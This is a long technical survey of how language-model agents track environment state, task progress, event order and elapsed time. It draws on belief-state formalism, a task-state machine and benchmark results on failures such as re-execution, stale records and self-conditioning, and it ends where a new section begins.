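# How language-model agents keep track of the state of their environment and their progress through a task

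## What an agent has to keep track of

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps. At each step the model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model, usually as text. People use such agents to write software, shop on websites, play text adventures and steer robots. Most agents see only a small part of their surroundings at any moment, so they have to work out from what has happened so far where things are, which parts of the task they have finished, and what is left to do. Researchers call this state tracking, and they study it separately because a model that can do every step of a task may still lose track of what it has done.

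A small household errand can show most of the difficulties. Someone tells an agent in a simulated kitchen to put two clean mugs in the cabinet. The kitchen has a sink and two dirty mugs, one blue and one white, each in cabinet 1, 2 or 3. The mugs belong in cabinet 4, which is empty. The agent starts in the middle of the room, empty-handed, with every door shut.

### The loop and the growing history

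Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the agent's loop in a form that much later work has kept. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its choice depends on the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is everything it has seen and done up to that point. The rule that turns a context into an action is the policy, $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. In a language-model agent the model itself is the policy, and the context is text in its prompt. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

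In the usual set-up, the model's weights do not change while it works, so the prompt is its only memory. The history in the prompt grows with every step, and most of it soon stops mattering. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, argue that a full history fills the prompt with irrelevant material, raises the cost of running each step and often leads to redundant actions. In the kitchen, the line that matters most halfway through the errand ("You put the blue mug in cabinet 4") is among a dozen others about doors, taps and empty shelves.

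Yao and colleagues made one change to the loop that agents in the ReAct format have used since, which was to let the model write sentences to itself as well as act. Formally, they enlarge the set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language and an element of $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought". A thought does not change the kitchen or bring back an observation. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, which the model uses to pick its next action. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) write the same thing as two draws in a row, first a thought $\tau_t \sim \pi^{\text{thought}}(\cdot \mid c_t)$ and then an action $a_t \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid c_t \oplus \tau_t)$, where $\oplus$ denotes appending the thought to the context.

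Because a thought stays in the prompt, it can also serve as a note. Yao and colleagues wrote example runs for the model to imitate. In the household examples, the agent uses its thoughts to split the goal into parts, track which part is complete, decide which comes next, and guess where an object is likely to be. Much of what ReAct agents write is therefore informal state tracking, such as "The blue mug is away, now I need the white one." But the format doesn't make the model write that sentence at the right moment, and nothing checks that it is true.

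The format helped when Yao and colleagues tested it with PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, on *ALFWorld*, a text game of household chores by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020). With thoughts, the best of six prompts solved 71% of the tasks. Without them, the best solved 45%, and the agents failed to split goals into smaller ones or lost track of the current state of the environment. The exception, which is relevant to the mugs, was tasks that call for two objects of the same kind, where the best prompt solved 41% with or without thoughts. This is weak evidence, because ALFWorld has only 17 test tasks of that type and 41% is seven games. However, it is the only type in which the agent has to know that it has already done the same thing once.

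### Hidden state and belief

The environment state, $s_t$, is everything that is true in the environment at time $t$, such as where each mug is, whether it is clean, which doors are open, and where the agent is standing. An environment is partially observable when the agent cannot determine $s_t$ from a single observation. ALFWorld is designed to be partially observable. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the agent reads only about the effect of its last action and about its current location. The agent doesn't know what is in a closed cabinet until it goes there and opens it.

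The standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and a reward, together with two probability rules. The transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the chance that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. The observation rule $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the chance of seeing $o$ once the environment is in $s'$. The agent never sees the state. What it can have is a belief state, a probability for every state given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far:

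$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t).$$

After each action the belief changes by a fixed rule,

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta \; O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s),$$

where $\eta$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum on the right is a prediction of where things will be after the action. The factor $O$ then corrects the prediction by what the agent actually saw.

If we consider only the blue mug, it is equally likely at the start to be in cabinet 1, 2 or 3, so the agent's belief is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. The agent opens cabinet 1 and finds it empty. Opening a door does not move the mug, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The correction step multiplies each cabinet's probability by the chance of finding cabinet 1 empty if the mug were in that cabinet, which is 0 for cabinet 1 and 1 for cabinets 2 and 3. The results are $0$, $1/3$ and $1/3$, which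 add up to only $2/3$, so we divide each by $2/3$ to get the new belief, $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$. Cabinets 2 and 3 are now each more likely to hold the mug, although the agent has opened neither.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, use probabilities to track where objects are in ALFWorld. Their program starts each object with equal probability in every place the game could have put it. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the others. When the agent finds the object, the program assigns all the probability to that place. The program stores the agent's own position and what it is carrying as plain facts, since it can read those from the game's replies.

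When the agent is tracking both mugs, its belief covers pairs of locations. If the game places the mugs independently, there are nine equally likely arrangements. Finding cabinet 1 empty rules out five of them and leaves four at $1/4$ each. Suppose the agent then opens cabinet 2 and sees only the blue mug. The one remaining arrangement has the white mug in cabinet 3, so the agent knows where it is without opening that cabinet. An agent that only listed what it had seen, without drawing conclusions, would have no entry for the white mug.

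Some actions are worth taking only because they change the agent's belief about its environment. Kumar and colleagues call these epistemic actions, and call actions that directly bring the goal nearer pragmatic. Opening cabinet 1 was a useful epistemic action even though it moved no mug. An agent that counts only completed steps as progress will therefore undervalue searching.

Strictly, "belief" means the probability distribution above, but many papers on language-model agents use the word for a structured piece of text. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, use it for a short record of the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations, and they say explicitly that it is not a probabilistic estimate. Both kinds of belief stand in for the whole history when the agent decides what to do. In a true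 POMDP, two histories that lead to the same exact belief call for the same best action, so the agent could discard the history and keep only the belief. A text record is not guaranteed to be sufficient in this way, and whether it is depends on what the model or the programmer chose to keep.

### One view, three right answers

To complete the errand, the agent takes the blue mug from cabinet 2, washes it, puts it in cabinet 4, shuts the doors and walks back to the middle of the room. It now sees exactly what it saw at the start, which is a sink, four shut doors and its own empty hands.

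At the start, the right action was to open a cabinet and look. Now it is to go to cabinet 3 and fetch the white mug. If the agent returns to the same spot after putting the mug away, it will have the same view a third time and should then stop. A policy that used only the current observation, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, could not distinguish these moments, so the information that separates them has to come from the history. This could mean four different things, which papers on agents often conflate.

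First, the environment state is different because cabinet 4 now holds a clean mug. An agent with a good estimate of the kitchen could get the right answer from that alone, because it knows that the goal requires two clean mugs and that one is in place, so one remains.

Task progress, meaning which steps of the job are done, open, blocked or cancelled, is also different from the state of the environment. In this errand progress follows from the state of the kitchen, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can diverge when someone else changes the task or moves things. If the user says that one mug will do after all, half the errand is cancelled even though nothing in the kitchen has moved. If a flatmate takes the blue mug out of cabinet 4 and drinks from it, whether the step "store the blue mug" is still done depends on whether "done" means that the mug is in the cabinet now or that the agent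 has put it there. This question doesn't come up in ALFWorld, where only the agent moves things, but an office assistant that shares its files with ten colleagues would meet it every day.

An agent also has to keep track of the order of events. By the middle of the errand, the history contains separate lines that put the blue mug in cabinet 2, at the sink and in cabinet 4. Each was true when the environment produced it, but only the latest is true now, so an agent that knows all three facts but not their order cannot tell where the mug is. Order also determines the effect of events. For example, washing a mug leaves it clean only if nobody drinks from it afterward. A plain transcript preserves order by the position of its lines, but a program that retrieves a few old lines from storage and pastes them back into the prompt may not.

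An agent also has to keep track of elapsed time, because the order of events doesn't show how long they took. "The agent put the mug in to soak, then came back to it" is equally true after ten seconds and after an hour. Many text games measure time only in steps, and the count matters mainly because the steps are limited. Elapsed time matters more when the environment changes on its own. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a house for school science experiments. At every step, heat passes between touching objects, and plants grow through their life stages if they have water and soil and die if they don't. An observation made ten steps ago may therefore be out of date even if the agent has done nothing since. Counting steps also doesn't measure clock time, because one action may take a second and the next may wait all afternoon for a reply.

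### Task progress as a state machine

Of the four, task progress has the loosest everyday meaning, and Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, give it an exact one. Their agents do office projects under the direction of a user who asks for steps turn by turn, often out of order, and sometimes changes the plan. They define the state of such a task as

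$$G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha).$$

$V$ is the set of steps. $E$ is the set of prerequisites, where a pair $(u, v)$ means that step $v$ requires step $u$. The function $\sigma$ gives each step one of the statuses TODO, BLOCKED, DONE and CANCELLED. $\alpha$ is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request.

A step's status follows from the record, and no one sets it by hand. A step is CANCELLED if the user has cancelled it. Otherwise, it is DONE if there is a verified execution of it, BLOCKED if there is none and any prerequisite is not yet done, and TODO in all other cases. Verification requires a receipt, such as a line that carries the step's own completion code and the fresh order number of the request, and the agent's statement that it has done the step does not count.

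The mug errand has four steps: wash blue, store blue, wash white and store white. Each storing step requires the matching washing step, so at the start both washing steps are TODO and both storing steps are BLOCKED. When the agent returns to the middle of the room after storing the blue mug, its view is the same as before, but $\sigma$ has changed: wash blue and store blue are now DONE, while wash white is still TODO and store white is still BLOCKED.

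The definition also specifies how the agent should respond to a request. If the requested step is TODO, or is finished but the user has authorised a repeat, the agent should execute it exactly once. If the step is finished and the user has not authorised a repeat, the agent should only confirm that the work is done. If the step is BLOCKED, the agent should name the missing prerequisites, and if it is CANCELLED, the agent should decline. If a message does not refer to any step, the agent should execute nothing.

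Users can revise the plan halfway through by cancelling a step, replacing a step's prerequisites, or dropping a single prerequisite. The last two keep later steps from getting stuck after a cancellation. If the user cancels washing the white mug and changes nothing else, the storing step waits forever. In the projects of Zhang and colleagues, a cancellation therefore comes with new prerequisites for the steps that depended on the cancelled one.

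A turn can go wrong in six ways, and each violation that Zhang and colleagues score falls under exactly one. In the kitchen examples, a user directs the errand step by step.

| Error | What the agent does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Executes a DONE step without authority to repeat it | The user mentions the blue mug again, and the agent washes it a second time |
| Superseded | Executes a CANCELLED step | The user has said one mug will do, and the agent stores the white one anyway |
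| Premature | Executes a BLOCKED step | The agent puts the white mug away dirty |
| Omission | Fails to execute an eligible step | The user asks for the white mug to be washed, and the agent replies that this has already happened |
| Unrequested | Executes a step other than the one the user asked for | The user asks for the blue mug to be washed, and the agent washes the white one |
| Refused redo | Refuses a repeat that the user has authorised | The user finds lipstick on the blue mug and orders a second wash, and the agent declines because the mug is DONE |

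Avoiding some of these errors makes others more likely. An agent that treats every mention of a step as an order will re-execute completed steps, while one that never repeats anything will refuse legitimate redos. Holding back whenever in doubt prevents premature steps but causes omissions. A general tendency towards caution or eagerness therefore can't eliminate all six errors, and the agent needs to know the step's actual status.

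The machine is deliberately narrow. It does not contain the location of the white mug, which belongs to the environment state. Its prerequisites specify which steps must come before others, not the order in which events happened. It has no clock, and Zhang and colleagues leave expiry dates, budgets and conflicting obligations out of their study. Some of the errors can occur only when the user keeps sending messages. In a game where the agent gets only one instruction, at the beginning, no one can cancel a step or authorise a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues built the machine to compare agents that only read the kind of record it keeps with agents that receive instructions from it or have their wrong actions refused.

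### Tracking, recall and planning

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent doing assigned work needs to know what it still has to do, and that a longer prompt or better search through old messages is not enough to provide this. Memory systems for agents retrieve what someone said earlier, and the usual tests measure that retrieval. The paper borrows the term "prospective memory" from psychology, where it means remembering to do something when the time comes. For example, when a user says "now put the white one away", the agent needs to know that the white mug has not been washed, and a search for similar sentences may not find that information.

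Even an agent with its complete history in the prompt has to infer that "store white is BLOCKED", because no line states it. The agent has to combine the instruction that the mugs be clean, the place where it last saw the white mug, and the absence of any later line in which it washed that mug. Inferring something from an absence is awkward because the evidence is the whole transcript rather than any single line.

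Tracking the current state is also different from planning, which is deciding what to do given that state. Kim and colleagues separate the two when they explain why ReAct agents fail. Some failures occur because agents lose track of their own situation, for example by returning to a place they have already searched or assuming they hold an object when they do not. Others come from short-sighted planning, where each action looks reasonable but the actions together neglect the goal. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. It might take the shortest route to cabinet 2 to fetch a blue mug that it took out twenty steps ago, which is sound planning based on a false picture of the kitchen. Or it might plan badly despite knowing where everything is, carrying a dirty mug to cabinet 4 before taking it to the sink.

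Poor state tracking and poor planning can look the same from outside. An agent that returns to an empty cabinet may have lost track of its first visit, or it may remember the visit and have no better idea. The success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes within the step limit, does not distinguish these causes. If adding a state tracker raises the success rate, the tracker helped, but not necessarily by making the agent's picture of the world more accurate. The extra text may also have improved the planning.

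### Three senses of temporal grounding

One family of remedies is called temporal grounding, a term with no settled meaning for agents. It can mean explicit information about the stage of the task ("blue mug stored, white mug still to wash"), the order of events ("you saw the mug in cabinet 2 before you put it in cabinet 4"), or elapsed time ("18 of 50 steps used", "eleven minutes since you put the mug in to soak"). In video research, the term instead means locating the moment in a clip that matches a description.

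Task progress, the order of events, elapsed time and the number of steps left are separate pieces of information, and an agent may have any one without the others. A stage label indicates task progress but not how long anything took. A column of timestamps gives order and duration, but the agent still has to work out which steps are complete. A step counter shows how many steps the agent has left but not what it has achieved; an agent on step 40 of a task to put away two mugs may have put away both or neither. When a paper reports that temporal information helps agents, the result applies to the kind of information the experiment supplied, and there is no particular reason to expect it to carry over to another kind. Proposals differ most over order and elapsed time.

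### The test environments

Much of the evidence on state tracking comes from a handful of text environments, and they put quite different demands on an agent.

ALFWorld is the most common benchmark, and the mug errand is modelled on it. Shridhar and colleagues built text versions of household scenes from an existing visual simulator, covering 120 kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" or "take apple 1 from table 1", and if a command fails, the reply is only that nothing happens. The usual test set has 134 tasks, set in rooms that are not in the training set. There are six types of task: put an object somewhere (24 tasks), examine it under a lamp (18), clean it and put it somewhere (31), heat it and put it somewhere (23), cool it and put it somewhere (21), and put two objects of one kind somewhere (17). "Put two clean mugs in the cabinet"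 combines the cleaning type with the two-object type. The agent gets no credit for partly completing a task. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) gives the agent 50 steps. According to Yao and colleagues, a single task can have more than 50 places to visit, so an agent that searches the same place twice may run out of steps.

Tasks in ScienceWorld require longer procedures. The benchmark has 30 tasks from 10 topics in the elementary school curriculum, set in 10 connected locations with up to 200 types of object. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It locates the fork, carries it to the workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, checks whether the bulb lights up, and then puts the fork in a blue or a green box depending on the result. The agent has to keep track of that result because the correct box depends on it, and the agent may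 no longer be able to see the bulb. Wang and colleagues score each task from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for subgoals, so the score also shows how far the agent got. They stopped their own agents after 100 steps.

TextCraft, which *ADaPT* (2023) introduced, tests almost nothing but how well an agent tracks its progress through a task. The agent has to make an item from the game Minecraft. It starts with a list of recipes, some of which are distractors, and it can fetch raw materials, craft, or check its inventory. In an example from *Multi$^2$* (2026), a beehive needs honeycomb and planks, which may need crafting steps of their own. These dependencies form a graph of prerequisites much like the $E$ of the task-state machine. Very little is hidden, because the recipes are in the prompt and one command lists everything the agent holds, so an agent that fails has probably lost its place in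 the recipe tree or miscounted. Rozanov and Rei set the limit at 40 steps.

*WebShop* (2022) simulates an online store with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 written shopping instructions. A typical instruction is to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. The agent can only search and click. Its score is the share of the desired attributes that the purchased product has, and a run counts as a success only if the product meets every requirement. Runs are short, at most 15 steps in Rozanov and Rei's experiments, and the pages contain a lot of text. The agent has to keep track of the requirements and what it has learned about the products it has looked at, but the store itself doesn't change.

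Jericho is an interface to classic text adventures, such as *Zork*, that were originally written to entertain people. Kim and colleagues use it as a test of common sense and memory. The games give points along the way, so researchers can report an average reward as well as the share of games an agent completes.

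## How agents lose track of a task

Suppose the agent in the kitchen washes the blue mug, stores it in cabinet 4, and five steps later takes it out and washes it again. The agent may have no record that the mug is clean, either because the line reporting the wash has dropped out of its prompt or because it never worked out what that line meant for the task. It may have an outdated record, such as a to-do list that still lists "wash the blue mug" as open. Or it may have a correct record, such as "blue mug washed and stored" a few lines up in the prompt, and fetch the mug anyway.

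These failures need different fixes. Writing more down helps an agent that has no record, but it does much less for one whose notes are out of date, and an agent that ignores its notes may well ignore longer ones too. To tell the failures apart, researchers either build artificial tasks in which little else can go wrong or read through failed runs one by one.

### The record is missing

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used a puzzle they call LinearWorld. For example, Ana, Ben and Cara stand at points 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Ana swaps places with Cara, then with Ben. The question is whether Ana is now to the left or right of Cara. She is to the right, because the order is now Cara, Ana, Ben. The puzzle is only a few lines long and includes all the information needed to solve it, but it doesn't state the answer,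 so a model has to compute it by applying the swaps in order.

Rezaee and colleagues ran 50 sequences of ten swaps and asked a question after each swap. With no swaps, GPT-3.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly, so it understood the set-up. It scored 54% after one swap and 48% after two, which is no better than guessing. Llama 3 70B scored 100% with no swaps, 82% after one and 54% after two. A simple program that ignored every swap and answered from the starting positions did about as well as these models did after two swaps.

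When the prompt told Llama 3 70B to write out its reasoning, its accuracy stayed between 72% and 90% through ten swaps. The written steps let the model record each intermediate order. Without them, the problem was mostly that the model never produced the current order, rather than that it forgot it. GPT-4o scored at least 96% for every number of swaps, with or without written reasoning, so the puzzle stopped being hard for the best models in 2024. It is still a clear example of how a model can have all the information but no record of the current state.

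Newer models struggle with much longer procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two numbers and a procedure with numbered steps, such as "add $S_1$ and $S_2$ to get $S_3$, subtract $S_2$ from $S_3$ to get $S_4$", and asked for the last value. The models had 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and the procedures had 5 to 95 steps. On average, the models' first answers were correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones.

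Many of the failures had causes other than wrong arithmetic. The share of outputs that contained any readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest recipes and the longest. Some models gave a result before carrying out the steps. Others wrote out fewer steps than the recipe contained, which Panda and colleagues call under-execution. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps dropped by 57 points. A model that carries out 60 of 95 steps and then reports a result has lost track of the task, and checking its arithmetic line by line would not reveal the problem. Models also very rarely recovered from a wrong first answer. Giving credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output, rather than only the first, raised the average score by less than a twentieth of a point.

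Panda and colleagues also tested what happened when a step could use any of the previous seven values instead of only the latest. Average accuracy fell by about 24 points. The operations were the same, but the model now had to find the right earlier value among several similar lines. This is the best evidence in the study that tracking is part of the difficulty. Arithmetic is also part of it, since models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where some results exceeded $10^{190}$. The 20% figure therefore reflects both tracking errors and difficulty with arithmetic. It also doesn't describe the leading commercial models, which Panda and colleagues did not test.

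An agent doing office work may find the right information early on and lose it before it is needed. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, consists of 108 tasks on a real desktop, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and copying the employee's details from an old report. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of this evidence, but it no longer had the exact daily allowances and attachments right by the time it submitted the form. XLANG Lab attributes this to agents often keeping such details only in their condensed reasoning, where they can disappear over several hundred steps.

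### The record is out of date

An agent's record can also go out of date before the agent uses it. In another task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent processes purchase orders while colleagues keep sending messages. One message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a different request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors again. Agents tended to keep following the rules they had read first. Once an early decision was part of their plan, they often did not revise it in response to later evidence.

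An agent can act on outdated information even when that information is only seconds old. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up drifts across the screen. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. An agent's own notes can also become outdated, for instance when they still list a file as locked after someone has released it.

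When XLANG Lab ran the benchmark in June 2026, its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Completion fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while none of the models compared by length finished any task that takes more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks contain more of everything that can go wrong, so this decline doesn't measure state tracking. XLANG Lab therefore labelled the tasks by the difficulties they contain. Agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to recover unstated information, follow many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice changes along the way. Only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, so there is little evidence on that last difficulty. The agents made little effort to catch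 their errors, and recovery and repair took up less than 7% of their activity.

An agent's record of its progress can go wrong even when nothing else changes. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent asked to reduce a product's price by 10%. The agent started on the product's page in the shop's administration site, worked out the new price correctly and typed it in. It only had to save the change, but instead it kept taking off another 10% until the run ended at step 30. The price on the screen was up to date throughout, but the agent had not updated its place in the task, so it still treated "reduce the price" as the next step. Clicking "save" ten times usually only wastes nine clicks, but each price cut applies to the result of the last one, so ten cuts of 10% leave about 35% of the original price.

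The same set-up also produced the opposite mistake. An agent had to find the walking time between two universities in Pittsburgh. It chose the right start, destination and means of travel, and then needed to click "Go". But the plan in its prompt already listed that step as complete, so the agent spent the rest of its 30 turns waiting for the results to load. In both runs, a single model chose the actions and rewrote the plan at every step. Zambrano and colleagues report that such agents often repeat actions or mark steps as complete too early, but they give examples rather than a count.

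In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to count the different ways agents fail. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, making the tasks longer in stages. A language model then read the failed runs and assigned them to seven categories, which can overlap. The examples below are theirs. The right-hand column, added here, gives the condition of the agent's record in each example.

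| Category | Example | The agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A database's column names change, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old ones | Out of date |
| Instruction | The user wants a block in a bowl of a different colour, and the agent picks the matching bowl | Not the problem: it misread the request |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | Not the problem: it chose a bad order of steps |
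| History error accumulation | A command fails silently, and the agent continues as if it had worked | Wrong from the start |
| False assumption | The agent takes it for granted that every table has a column for the creation date | Never checked |
| Memory limitation | The agent scrolls through a long list, and the earlier figures drop out of its prompt | Missing |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new goods, then puts a refurbished item in the cart although the instruction is still in its prompt | Correct but unused |

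The first four categories accounted for 72.5% of the failures and the last three for 27.5%. Wang, Bai and colleagues divided the categories by whether a failure arises during the run or from the way someone built the agent, so the 27.5% doesn't measure the share of failures that come from bad records. A stale list of column names, for example, counts towards the larger group, along with planning errors. The labels also depend partly on judgement. On a sample of 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels agreed with those of one human at 0.84.

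### The record is correct but the agent does not use it

In one of the runs that Wang, Bai and colleagues print, an agent on a shopping site had to add a laundry detergent to a wish list and find the total of the latest cancelled order. It added the detergent and noted that it had done so. It then opened the list of orders and found the total, $365.42, so it only had to report the figure. But in the same note as the total, it wrote that it now needed to add a detergent to the wish list, although it had recorded doing so one step earlier. It then began searching for a detergent.

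*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to calculate how much an agent could have done with the information it had, which is hard to learn from a single run. The agent works at a simulated terminal with 28 tools, which do things like list files or test a network connection. Each tool has a meaningless name such as "fn_3d8a", so the agent has to experiment to find out what it does. An episode has five tasks, and each task needs four of the tools. In the version with "mapping drift", seven of the 28 names change places between tasks. The labels in a tool's output stay the same, so an agent that has used the tool before can recognise it under its new name.

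An agent that has kept a map of which name belonged to which tool can recover in a few calls. Suppose that only three names have moved. Before the change, A read files, B tested connections and C listed folders. The agent now wants to read a file, so it calls A and gets a list of folders. Its map has the folder tool at C. A tool can't have two names, so C must now belong to a different tool, which makes it a sensible name to try next. The agent calls C and gets the connection test, which used to be at B. It then calls B, which reads the file. Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing. The agent doesn't have to know how many names have moved, or even that they moved in a cycle.

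With seven names in the cycle, tracing takes six extra calls, while trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average. Often the agent needs no extra calls, because none of the tools for its task has moved. The chance that at least one of the four has moved is

$$1 - \binom{21}{4} \Big/ \binom{28}{4} \approx 0.71,$$

so the expected cost is $0.71 \times 6 \approx 4.25$ extra calls per task, or 17 over the four changes in an episode.

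The agents took many more actions under drift. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes with and without drift, but drift raised its average from 115.8 actions per episode to 193.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 80.8 to 152.4 in the episodes it completed. Toh and colleagues found that the agents either kept calling tools by names that no longer worked or searched through the tools exhaustively. Giving the models more room to reason improved their completion rates, but mainly by letting them search for longer.

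Some of the extra calls come from gaps in the agents' records rather than from a failure to use a correct record. The figure of 17 assumes that the agent has identified all 28 tools before the first change, which takes 47 calls, and neither model ever did so. After the first task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had successfully used about 21 tools on average and Claude Sonnet 5 about 22, so some of the trails would have led to a tool missing from the map. But the agents knew most of the tools and generally failed to pick up the pattern even after several changes, so gaps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

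ScrambleToolBench also tests whether an agent knows which parts of its record to discard. In some tasks, a command starts a countdown of ten actions, and every reply includes the number remaining. If the agent hasn't submitted the right answer by the end, the environment resets and generates new intermediate values. The agent should then discard any passcodes or file numbers it noted before the reset, keep what it learned about each tool, which is still correct, and repeat the same procedure more quickly. With countdowns, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 14 of 20 episodes instead of 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 16 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13. Those losses combine the effects of hurry and of the resets, so they can't be used to measure how often an agent kept using an old value.

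Toh and colleagues let some agents save tool descriptions and recipes in a store that survived the resets. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 18 of the 20 countdown episodes and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 16. The store did not lead agents to discover cycle tracing, and it could also preserve errors. Under drift, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with the store (2.76 calls per task) than without it (2.38).

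The hardest version combined drift and countdowns with random timeouts on 15% of valid calls. An agent should retry after a timeout but update its map when a name has moved. If it confuses the two, it either discards good entries or keeps bad ones. Across 15 models without the store, the average completion rate was 93% with ordinary tool names, 32% with scrambled names and 3% with all the complications together. Claude Sonnet 5, which had passed every episode with drift alone, passed none of the hardest version. When Toh and colleagues published these results in August 2026, the best scores on this version were 25% without the store, by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 50% with it, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

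### How errors add up

Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, then it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level $s$. The limit is about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on a test of single steps, therefore allows a task ten times as long.

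The formula is useful for intuition, but it predicts real results badly. In the experiment by Panda and colleagues, an accuracy of 63% over five steps corresponds to about 91% per step. At that rate, the models would get roughly one answer in 6,500 right over 95 steps, but they got 20% right. This is probably because the average combines strong models with weak ones and easy recipes with hard ones, and the easy combinations still often succeed at 95 steps. For example, an agent that never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half has an average accuracy of 99% per step, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, not the 37% that the formula predicts.

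Mistakes also depend on one another within a run. An agent that believes a failed command has worked will get several later steps wrong for the same reason. But many mistakes are harmless. A ReAct agent in ALFWorld that reopens a cabinet it has already searched loses a step but can still finish the task. An agent's accuracy can also change as a run goes on, and Sinha and colleagues set out to measure this change.

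Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning by giving models the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no choice of strategy and no outside knowledge. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about an even chance of reaching turn 69.

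Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so carried-forward errors alone can't explain the decline. The cause could have been the growing length of the prompt or the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To find out, they rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

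Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as the share of errors rose. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem either.

When Qwen3 models thought before answering, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The models also had no access to their earlier thinking, and in the samples that the researchers inspected, their new thinking did not refer back to earlier answers. Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up a handful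 of numbers, while GPT-5, the strongest model in the 2025 comparison, could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

Self-conditioning is therefore not inevitable in long tasks, at least in a problem as simple as a running total. But Sinha and colleagues report that it is also a significant source of failure for agents in ALFWorld and WebShop. For models that did not think, removing earlier turns from the prompt also reduced the effect. An agent in a kitchen can't simply remove its earlier turns, because they may hold its only evidence of where the mugs are.

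## Writing down the state before each action

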